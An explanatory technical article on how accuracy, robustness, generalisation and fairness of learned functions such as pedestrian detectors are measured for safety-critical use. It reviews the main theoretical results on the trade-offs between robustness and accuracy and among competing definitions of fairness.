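# Accuracy, robustness, generalisation and fairness of machine-learned functions in safety-critical systems

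## Learned functions in safety-critical systems and how their qualities are measured

A learned function is a component whose input-output behaviour developers have fitted to data instead of writing as rules. For example, the pedestrian detector in a modern car takes a camera image and outputs a judgement on whether a person is in the car's path. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage, such as an aircraft, a ventilator or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. The detector becomes part of such a system once it can trigger the brakes. A white paper by fortiss, a research institute in Munich, describes this arrangement, in which learned sensing feeds a module that assesses the situation and starts the manoeuvre.

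Four qualities affect how far people can rely on a learned function. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. Robustness is how well its performance holds when something disturbs the input, such as fog or an attacker. Generalisation is how well its performance on the training data carries over to inputs it was not trained on. Fairness concerns whether some groups of people bear more of the errors than others. All four depend on which data the developers collected and how much, and changing the data to improve one quality can make another worse.

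Safety engineers are used to far lower error rates than machine learning delivers. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee compares 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, since aviation engineers usually count failures per flight hour and ImageNet errors are counted per picture, but the two rates differ by a factor of thirty million. The committee concludes that machine learning alone cannot close the gap, so the surrounding system has to help, for instance with radar that works where the camera fails.

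### Training data in place of a specification

Most learned functions that interpret images come from supervised learning. Developers collect examples, and people attach to each one the answer they want, known as the label: a box around every pedestrian, say. The function $f_\theta$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters, of which a large neural network has millions or billions. A loss function $L$ scores how wrong an output is, and training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

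$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its label. Nothing in the expression mentions brakes or injury. In this plain form every example also has the same weight, so a condition that makes up 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in the average, and the search can accept poor results there in exchange for slightly better ones elsewhere.

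Developers divide their data into three separate sets: a training set to fit the parameters, a validation set to compare candidate models and settings, and a test set to measure the finished function. The test result means little if the test set has influenced any earlier choices. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which publishes guidance for companies seeking approval of learned functions in aviation, makes keeping the sets independent a formal objective in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (March 2024). It also warns that a team that changes its data or training after a disappointing test may need a new test set. EASA has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning.

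In conventional engineering, a component has a written functional specification, and testers check the component against it. With machine learning, the National Academies write, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". It is not clear how anyone would define in terms of pixels whether an image contains a car or a person, so the examples have to serve as the definition.

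When labelled examples replace a written requirement, reviewers find it much harder to notice an omission, such as wheelchairs missing from two million images. Annotators' mistakes also become part of the specification. If annotators leave out half-hidden pedestrians, the function learns to ignore them, and these misses will count as correct on a test set with the same omissions. The function may also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal link to it. The committee cites a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

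Training examples cannot include every possible combination of camera image and laser scan, so safety rests on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that the function's answer for an input between training examples lies between the answers for those examples. The committee admits that it uses the idea of interpolation informally, because every image is far from every other when measured pixel by pixel, as the National Academies also note. This makes it hard to define what the training data cover.

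### Operating domain, hazard and risk

A claim that a function is safe must specify the conditions it covers. The operating domain (called the "operational design domain" in standards) is the stated set of conditions in which the makers intend the function to work, for example dry motorways in daylight. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that for complex systems, or where the data already exist, this description often remains incomplete, although certification in many fields requires one. The system also needs to detect when it has left the domain. Satellite positioning can establish that a car is on a motorway, but fog is harder to detect, and if a learned component does the checking, that component makes errors of its own.

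A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as, for a braking system, a person in the path of a moving car. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, in the simplest form by multiplying them. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills a hundred people carries the same risk as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an accident that kills one. Safety is then a matter of degree, and the National Academies regard a system as safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. Properties of the data cannot determine this level, and the National Academies add that settling it takes a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public.

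### Missed hazards and false alarms

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) defines accuracy as the number of correct classifications divided by the number of all classifications, normally on data held out from training. Accuracy is a poor guide for rare hazards. If a person is in the car's path in one image out of a thousand, a detector that never reports anyone is 99.9% accurate but useless.

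Two other rates are more telling. The miss rate is the share of real hazards that the function fails to detect, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs on which it raises an alarm. Most detectors produce a score, and developers choose the threshold above which the car brakes; lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. The expected cost per input is

$$R = \pi\, m\, C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\, f\, C_{\text{false}}$$

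where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that contain a hazard, $m$ the miss rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate, and the two $C$ terms are the costs of one error of each type. A miss can kill the person in the road. A false alarm brakes the car for nobody, which usually costs some discomfort and occasionally a rear-end collision, and drivers who experience it often may switch the system off.

A miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but harmless inputs far outnumber real hazards. In a million images with 100 real hazards, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would make a vehicle brake needlessly about 100 times, or once for every real hazard. Engineers therefore cannot eliminate misses by making the vehicle brake at every shadow. The National Academies describe the same difficulty for the component that checks whether a system is still inside its operating domain, which must catch practically every departure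 with an acceptable false-alarm rate.

### One average and what it leaves out

Take an invented pedestrian detector. Its developers test it on 10,000 encounters, each with a real pedestrian in the car's path.

| Condition | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Night | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| All | 10,000 | 85 | 0.85% |

The overall figure of 0.85% is true of neither condition. It is a weighted average, and with $q$ for the share of encounters that happen at night it reads

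$$M(q) = (1-q)\times 0.5\% + q\times 4\%$$

The test had $q = 0.1$. A delivery firm that buys the same car and meets half of its pedestrians after dark gets $M(0.5) = 2.25\%$, more than two and a half times the reported rate. The increase comes entirely from the larger share of pedestrians met after dark, since the detector and the difficulty of each image are unchanged.

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix in use. The National Academies trace it to gaps in the training data, to simulated data that differ from reality, and to changes in how common different cases are, as when a veterans' hospital adopts an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. The delivery firm's problem is milder than the hospital's because its supplier measured the night-time miss rate and can recompute the average for any mix of day and night. If the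 supplier had never tested in snow, it could not calculate the miss rate for those conditions.

The obvious remedy is to report results separately for each stratum, or part of the operating domain or population. The worst-group error, $E_{\text{worst}} = \max_g E_g$, is the error rate in the stratum where the function does worst. For the invented detector it is 4%, and no mix of day and night can push the average above that as long as the rates within the strata hold. This makes the worst-group error attractive for safety purposes, but it depends on how the testers divide the data. Suppose that 100 of the night encounters involved a child and the detector missed 10 of them, with the other 30 misses falling among 900 adults. The night-time rate is still 4%, but the worst-group error is now 10%. An estimate based on ten misses is also imprecise, and confidence bounds show how imprecise.

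When the strata are groups of people, the differences become a question of fairness. EASA uses "fairness" only for people and treats imbalances in data sources as a matter of data quality, which sensibly separates discrimination from the effects of conditions such as darkness. Sanderson and colleagues describe two competing definitions of fairness. Under the individual version, the fairest function has the lowest error rates for the largest percentage of individuals, while under the group version it has similar error rates across groups. The individual version amounts to maximising overall accuracy, so a function can count as fair even if it does badly for a small group. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, measures the group version as the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups.

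For a function that detects hazards, the miss rate is usually the better thing to compare, since it is the misses that leave people unprotected. Equal miss rates between groups $a$ and $b$ require

$$P(\text{no alarm}\mid \text{hazard}, a) = P(\text{no alarm}\mid \text{hazard}, b)$$

a condition that the machine-learning literature knows as equality of opportunity. The invented detector fails it at night, with 10% for children against 3.3% for adults. But a detector can pass and still be bad. Its developers could satisfy the equation by degrading the results for adults until it missed 90 of the 900, sixty more than before, without saving a single child. This is levelling down: making groups equal by worsening results for the better-served group without helping the other.

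### Robust accuracy and the generalisation gap

The 0.85% also carries no information about disturbed inputs. For natural disturbances such as fog or sensor noise, testers can film or simulate the disturbance and report a miss rate for it like that of any other stratum. Adversarial inputs need a different measure. Somebody has altered such an input slightly and on purpose so that the function errs; the National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus that a well-known image classifier labels an ostrich after a change that the human eye cannot detect. An average over random alterations would mean little, because an attacker picks the worst one. Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if the right answer survives every allowed alteration:

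$$A_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x_i\rVert \le \varepsilon\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the largest change the test allows, for instance to any one pixel. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula gives ordinary accuracy. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the value can only fall or stay the same.

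Testers cannot try every alteration, so they run an optimisation. In Cresswell's formulation, it searches for the input within radius $\varepsilon$ of the original that maximises the loss. The original input fails if the search finds an error. A better search might find errors that this one missed, so robust accuracy measured only by attacks is an upper limit on the true value.

The generalisation gap is the error rate on new inputs from the same source minus the error rate on the training data. If the hypothetical detector missed 0.1% of the encounters in its training set and 0.85% of those in its test set, the gap is 0.75 percentage points. A network may make no errors on its training data, but the National Academies warn that this guarantees nothing about its performance on new images. Theorems that bound the loss on new data exist, but their assumptions do not hold in practice. A small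 gap is also weak evidence that a function will perform well in use, because a test set from the same source as the training set has the same omissions. If the developers filmed all their data in southern Spain, the gap would not measure how the detector performs in a Norwegian winter.

### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it covers every condition in the operating domain, and representative if those conditions appear in the same proportions as in actual use. The two requirements can conflict when some conditions are rare, because a dataset of limited size that matches actual use may contain no examples of them, and adding examples can make them over-represented. Engineers nevertheless often name the two together as if they were one requirement.

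EASA describes one way to assess completeness, which is to divide the domain into cells, one for each combination of operating parameters, and count the data points in each. Suppose developers distinguish four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, four distances and five types of pedestrian, which makes 400 cells. If one encounter in a million involves a child far ahead in snow at night, a fleet that records 100,000 encounters without selecting them will probably record none, and it would need to record fifty million to expect fifty. Developers are more likely to stage the scene, film more in winter or simulate it. Each of these methods fills empty cells, but it also means that the proportions in the data no longer match those in operation.

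If the day-and-night test used 5,000 encounters of each kind, the night-time miss rate would be based on 200 misses instead of 40, making it much more reliable. But the unweighted average would be 2.25%, which is wrong for anyone who meets a tenth of their pedestrians at night. Weighting each stratum of the test set by its share in actual use corrects the average to 0.85%, if that share is known. Adding night images to a training set changes the function itself, perhaps making it worse by day, and someone then has to choose between two versions of the detector.

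EASA asks applicants to consider both completeness and representativeness in the training, validation and test sets. For one completeness check, it expects data points to be spread evenly across a plot and suggests thinning out dense clusters. This makes the data less representative unless actual use is evenly spread too. The National Academies' approach seems more workable. They would design the training data scenario by scenario so that the function reaches the accuracy it needs in each. They would then use a separate, much smaller set, matched as closely as possible to actual use, to bring the function's stated probabilities into line with observed frequencies.

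### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones, but those assumptions are its weakness. For some networks, formal methods can prove that no pixel change below a given size alters the output. However, the National Academies call the classes of alteration these methods handle highly restrictive and add that the methods do not scale to large networks. A simple limit on pixel changes does not capture a change in the weather, for example.

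Test statistics estimate an error rate, with a margin of uncertainty, for the mix of conditions from which the testers drew their sample. They do not show why the errors occur. To find out, researchers can run a controlled experiment in which they change one thing, such as the number of night images in training, hold the rest fixed and compare the results. This shows what caused the difference in the models and datasets they used, but another network may react differently.

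Only observing systems in use provides direct evidence of what they encounter. Developers can test whether a function flags unfamiliar objects by showing it objects they kept out of training. This test assumes that those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the function will encounter later, and the National Academies concede that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. Records from roads and hospitals also have defects, because sites differ in many ways at once and a hazard that the function missed may go unrecorded if it had no consequences.

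A certification trial tests the rules by having engineers try to produce the evidence a regulator would demand. For EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis tried out methods on three aviation applications, including detecting aircraft damage in images. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence how complete and representative a dataset is, but none of the tools they tested could isolate even some of these factors. The results always needed expert interpretation, so for now an applicant's claim that a dataset is complete is a reasoned judgement supported by measurements.

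## Theory: robustness, accuracy and the amount of training data

Developers can train a function to withstand adversarial inputs, but it then usually makes more mistakes on ordinary ones. The standard technique is adversarial training. At each step, the training program looks for the small alteration of each example that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered example:

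$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert x'-x_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_i\big)$$

The right response depends on why ordinary accuracy falls. If the task makes robustness and accuracy incompatible, someone has to choose between them. If the developers have too few examples, they can collect more, and if the training method is the cause, they can look for a better one. Mathematicians have proved results that support each explanation, mostly for invented tasks far simpler than interpreting a camera image, so much of the dispute is about which invented task resembles the real ones.

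### A task in which the two qualities conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task that no function can solve both accurately and robustly. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, and each is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

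$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt d = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is far more reliable because the random parts largely cancel. It has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d = 0.01$, so the mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A function that returns the sign of the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

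Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$, which is small compared with its standard deviation of 1. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature changes its mean from $+0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average of the weak features is then centred three of its standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A function that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attacker.

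A cleverer combination of features does not help. Let $p$ be the reliability of the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any function with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta \qquad\text{whenever } \varepsilon\ge 2\eta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a function that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%.

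The bound holds because the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. When the strong feature is right, the altered input looks just like an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a function that classifies one correctly must misclassify the other. Let $u$ be the error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is right, and $v$ the rate on those where it is wrong. The ordinary error is $pu+(1-p)v$, and the accuracy under this attack is $pv+(1-p)u$. If the ordinary error is 1%, $v$ cannot exceed 20%, because inputs whose strong feature is wrong make up 5% of the total. The accuracy under attack is then at most 95% of 20%, which is the 19% in the bound.

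This conflict is inherent in the task and remains even with unlimited data, because the proof does not involve a training set. The training method only affects which function the developers get. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a common type of linear classifier and weak features that are slightly stronger, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training gives $p$ for both.

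Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, generalises the example. If a disturbance swaps the weak features of the two classes and leaves the strong feature unchanged, any function more accurate than the strong feature is also less robust, provided that $p$ exceeds one half. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues already implies this, so Liu mainly adds that the exact distributions matter little. Liu also states an identity that gives accuracy under disturbance from ordinary accuracy and the share of answers that stay the same. With two classes, the identity holds only if the disturbance is as likely to flip a wrong answer as a right one, a condition Liu does not state. A deliberate attacker flips only right answers, so the identity is a poor basis for claims about attacks.

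### Splitting the robust error

A function can fail on an altered input because it was wrong already or because the alteration changed its answer. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) separates the two as natural error and boundary error:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = \underbrace{P\big(f(x)\ne y\big)}_{\text{natural error}} + \underbrace{P\big(f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x')\ne y \text{ for some allowed } x'\big)}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

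In the example above, averaging the weak features gives a natural error of about 0.1% and a boundary error of about 99.7%. Using the strong feature gives a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of zero.

The same paper introduces TRADES, a training method with one term for each kind of error. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary examples. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises any difference between the outputs for $x$ and for its worst alteration. A higher $\lambda$ reduces boundary error but increases natural error, so choosing $\lambda$ makes the trade-off explicit.

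The split holds for every function on every task, so it cannot show that lowering one part must raise the other. Some of the loss that developers see with TRADES may come from details of the method. *THAT* (2021), which proposes an alternative, points out that when there are many classes, those to which the function gives almost no probability dominate the second term.

### How many more examples robustness takes

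In a different invented task, an accurate and robust function does exist, but finding it takes far more data. In this task, from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), each input is $y\theta^*$ plus normal noise, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of $d$ numbers with typical size 1. The noise in each number has standard deviation $\sigma$, of order $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is still enough, with high probability, for an ordinary error of at most 1%, because the function only has to check whether a new input points in roughly the same direction as the example.

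Achieving an equally low robust error takes $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to a constant factor. The paper also proves that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%, about the same as random guessing.

A rough calculation for linear functions explains the square root. With one example, the function's weights are $\theta^*$ plus noise. When the function adds up $d$ products to classify an ordinary input, the noise mostly cancels. An attacker can prevent this by moving every number in the input by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, so that every change pushes the sum towards the wrong class. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The extra advantage that the noise gives the attacker becomes small once $n$ reaches about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$,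 which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, $d = 784$ and $\sqrt d = 28$, so at a fixed attack size, robust learning in this model would take on the order of 28 times as many examples. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is about 390. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so these numbers indicate how fast the requirement grows but cannot be used to calculate how many examples a system needs.

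They may not even apply to the handwritten digits of MNIST, the best-known images of 28 by 28 pixels, because almost all MNIST pixels are black or white. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if every feature has only two possible values, a function can undo the attack by rounding each feature to the nearer value, and one example is again enough. A rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples that networks needed on MNIST, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

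The loss in the Gaussian task comes from a shortage of data, and a better training method cannot make up for it. The proof is also relevant beyond deliberate attacks, because it uses one fixed alteration per class, chosen without knowledge of the function. A systematic natural change could in principle do the same damage, although a sensor fault would have to produce a very unfavourable pattern.

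### Correct examples that make a function worse

A need for more data explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy even though the altered examples have correct labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how training on such examples can reduce ordinary accuracy in a linear task without noise, where a perfect function exists.

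Their smallest example has three features. The true weights of the first two are 1 and 0, and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$, which carries no information about either. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. If we add a correctly labelled example, $(1,1,0)$ with output 1, the smallest weights that fit are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

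Whether this matters depends on the inputs in actual use. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average squared sizes of the first two features, and the features are uncorrelated, the squared error goes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$, it rises from 1 to 2.75. This happens because there are too few examples and the training method favours small weights regardless of the size of the features. Enough examples to determine all three weights would remove the error.

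Unlabelled inputs can also help, because they contain information about the sizes of the features. In robust self-training, developers first train an ordinary function on the labelled examples and use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs. They then train a second function that fits the labelled examples and their alterations while staying as close as possible to the first function's answers on the unlabelled inputs.

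In the three-feature example, staying close means avoiding a large wrong weight on the large feature. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$, the best weights that still fit the added example are $\tfrac{10}{11}$ and $\tfrac{1}{11}$, and the error falls to about 0.09, from 1 for the ordinary function. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression the method never raises the ordinary error and achieves the lowest possible robust error. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found that the method removed most of the loss in a toy problem shaped like a staircase.

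The proof assumes that labels contain no noise, that alterations never change the right answer and that some linear function is perfect. Any of these assumptions could fail for a pedestrian detector. A company with cars on the road can collect unlabelled footage cheaply, but the first function's mistakes go into the labels, as annotators' mistakes do. Footage from outside the operating domain would also give the wrong feature sizes.

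### Whether real images contain the conflict

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the example of Tsipras and colleagues depends on an overlap between classes that common image datasets lack. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label, where distance is the largest difference in any pixel value and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

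| Image set | Usual attack size | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance in the table is more than twice the attack size, as their theorem requires. If two classes are at least $2r$ apart, an image that moves by less than $r$ is still nearer to its own class than to the other. A function that picks the class with the nearest member therefore classifies every image and every allowed alteration correctly. They conclude that the trade-off is "*not intrinsic*" to image classification and attribute it to current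 training methods.

Constructing the function in this proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. Its existence does not mean that anyone can find it from a limited sample, as Schmidt and colleagues show. The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, every pair will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is fifty times the attack size of 0.06. The classes look well separated by this measurement, yet the conflict between robustness and accuracy provably exists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about all possible images, while their measurements are about the images in the datasets.

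Raghunathan and colleagues argue more simply that human vision is an accurate and robust function, because people recognise the altered images without difficulty. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied that people do worse than machine-learned models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use features that people ignore. Both could be right if an accurate and robust function exists at the human level, and accuracy and robustness conflict only in the last few percentage points above it. Those points matter in a safety-critical system. A distant pedestrian in fog may occupy so few pixels that a small alteration makes the image identical to one of a signpost, and then no function can classify both correctly. Curated benchmarks contain few such images.

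Larger training sets could in principle show whether the loss of ordinary accuracy is inherent or caused by scarce data, because only a loss caused by scarcity would shrink as data grow. The results so far are mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in ordinary error between adversarial and standard training on CIFAR-10 narrowed with more labelled examples. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful.

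The generalisation gap is the stronger evidence that the lost accuracy has a remediable cause. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured a gap of 16.3 percentage points on ordinary images after adversarial training, against 6.2 after ordinary training. They then added dropout, a routine technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised ordinary and robust accuracy for every robust training method they tried it with, although on CIFAR-10 the robust accuracy of two methods fell slightly. At least part of the lost accuracy on these benchmarks therefore comes from the training method and too little data. How much would remain with ideal training is unknown.

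### The size of the model

Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. If it is small, a small alteration cannot move the output far. For $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each and a model with $P$ parameters, they prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

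$$\text{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, the part that no function of the input could predict, and $\gamma$ is how far the training error lies below $\sigma^2$. A model with about as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant grows with $\sqrt d$. To keep the constant from growing, the model needs about $nd$ parameters.

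The proof first considers one smooth function, fixed before the data are drawn. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, this function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. Its chance of matching $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/\text{Lip}^2}$. A model with $P$ parameters can represent roughly $e^P$ distinct functions, so we can expect one of them to fit only if $P$ is at least about $nd/\text{Lip}^2$.

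Bubeck and Sellke compare this with earlier experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Because the images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, they replace 784 with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 and estimate that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at three million. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, far more than the robustly trained networks of the time had.

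They call the comparison highly speculative, and the constants in the theorem support this. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves the law again with a factor of 1/512 and extends it, among other cases, to data in which each example depends on the one before, as in video frames. With that factor and Gaussian inputs, for 60,000 examples of 784 numbers each, the law requires a Lipschitz constant above 1 only if the model has fewer than about 180 parameters. The law describes how the required model size grows, but it cannot set a minimum size for a real detector.

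The law's assumptions also limit where it applies. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops two of them, including isoperimetry. But the original law only applies to functions that fit their training data more closely than the label noise warrants, and Bubeck and Sellke note that developers could avoid it by stopping training earlier. The limit therefore comes from the choice of model and training method. More data makes it stricter, because the number of parameters required grows in proportion to $n$. If robustness took 28 times as many examples, it would also take 28 times as many parameters under the law.

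### Attacks and shortcuts

All these results treat robustness as resistance to small alterations of an input. Training for this can also change how a function performs on a different mix of inputs. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a task with one feature that always agrees with the label and a shortcut feature that agrees with it in, for example, 95% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The paper fits a linear function, alters the training data to increase that function's errors, fits a second function to the altered data and compares the two functions on the test examples.

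The effect depends on how reliable the shortcut is and how easy it is to detect. If the shortcut nearly always agrees with the label and is easier to detect than the real feature, the second function relies on it more, and accuracy falls in the groups where the shortcut misleads. With a moderately reliable shortcut, limiting the change to each feature separately can instead make the function rely on it less. The same happens with a very reliable shortcut if the real feature is easy to detect.

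Wang and colleagues confirmed this with ordinary adversarial training, though only on synthetic data that matched their assumptions. For the classifier that took snow as evidence of a bear, adversarial training might reduce or increase its reliance on snow, depending on whether snow is easier to recognise than a bear. Developers who train a detector to resist attacks should therefore measure its miss rate again in every stratum, including those attackers are unlikely to target.

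## Theory: fairness, accuracy and the make-up of the training data

The invented pedestrian detector missed 10% of children at night and 3.3% of adults. Its developers could collect more images of children, add a thermal camera, lower the threshold at which the car brakes, or change the training to make the two rates equal. Which of these helps depends on what causes the difference. The developers also have to decide what should be equal, because on most tasks no function can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once.

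### Equal error rates and equally reliable alarms

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that when two groups reoffend at different rates, ratings that are equally reliable for both must have different error rates. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings led to unequal error rates.

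The argument holds for any yes-or-no classification, including a medical diagnosis. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of a group that has the disease. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who really have it. FPR is the false-alarm rate and FNR the miss rate. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

This follows from counting alarms. In a group with base rate $p$, correct alarms make up a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group and false alarms a share $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. The PPV is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 patients each, with base rates of 10% and 30%.

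| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 300 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Healthy and flagged | 20 | 60 |
| False-alarm rate | 20 of 900 = 2.2% | 60 of 700 = 8.6% |

A healthy patient in group B is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group A. If the false-alarm rate in group B were also 2.2%, another quantity would have to differ between the groups. If the miss rate stayed at 20%, the PPV in group B would rise to 94%, so an alarm would be more likely to be correct in group B than in group A. If the PPV stayed at 80%, the tool would find only 62 of the 300 ill patients in group B, a miss rate of 79%.

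*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that output a probability. The scores can meet three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The first condition is calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% are ill. The second is that ill people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that healthy people do too.

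A few lines are enough to see why. Let $x$ be the average score of ill people and $y$ that of healthy people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, $p$ must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect ($x = 1$ and $y = 0$). Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the conditions hold approximately, the task must be close to one of these two cases.

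More training examples cannot remove this conflict, because the theorem already assumes that the tool's estimates equal the true probability for every combination of features. More informative features can reduce it. If the PPV in the example rose to 99%, the false-alarm rates would be 0.09% and 0.35%. Their ratio would not change, but the difference would shrink from 6.3 percentage points to about a quarter of a point.

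### Choosing a definition for a diagnosis and for a hazard

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. Public opinion is unlikely to settle the choice either. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in insurance, hiring, sentencing and mortgages, and found that their preferences among fairness, accuracy and resistance to manipulation changed with the scenario. The use of the output seems a better guide to which condition to give up.

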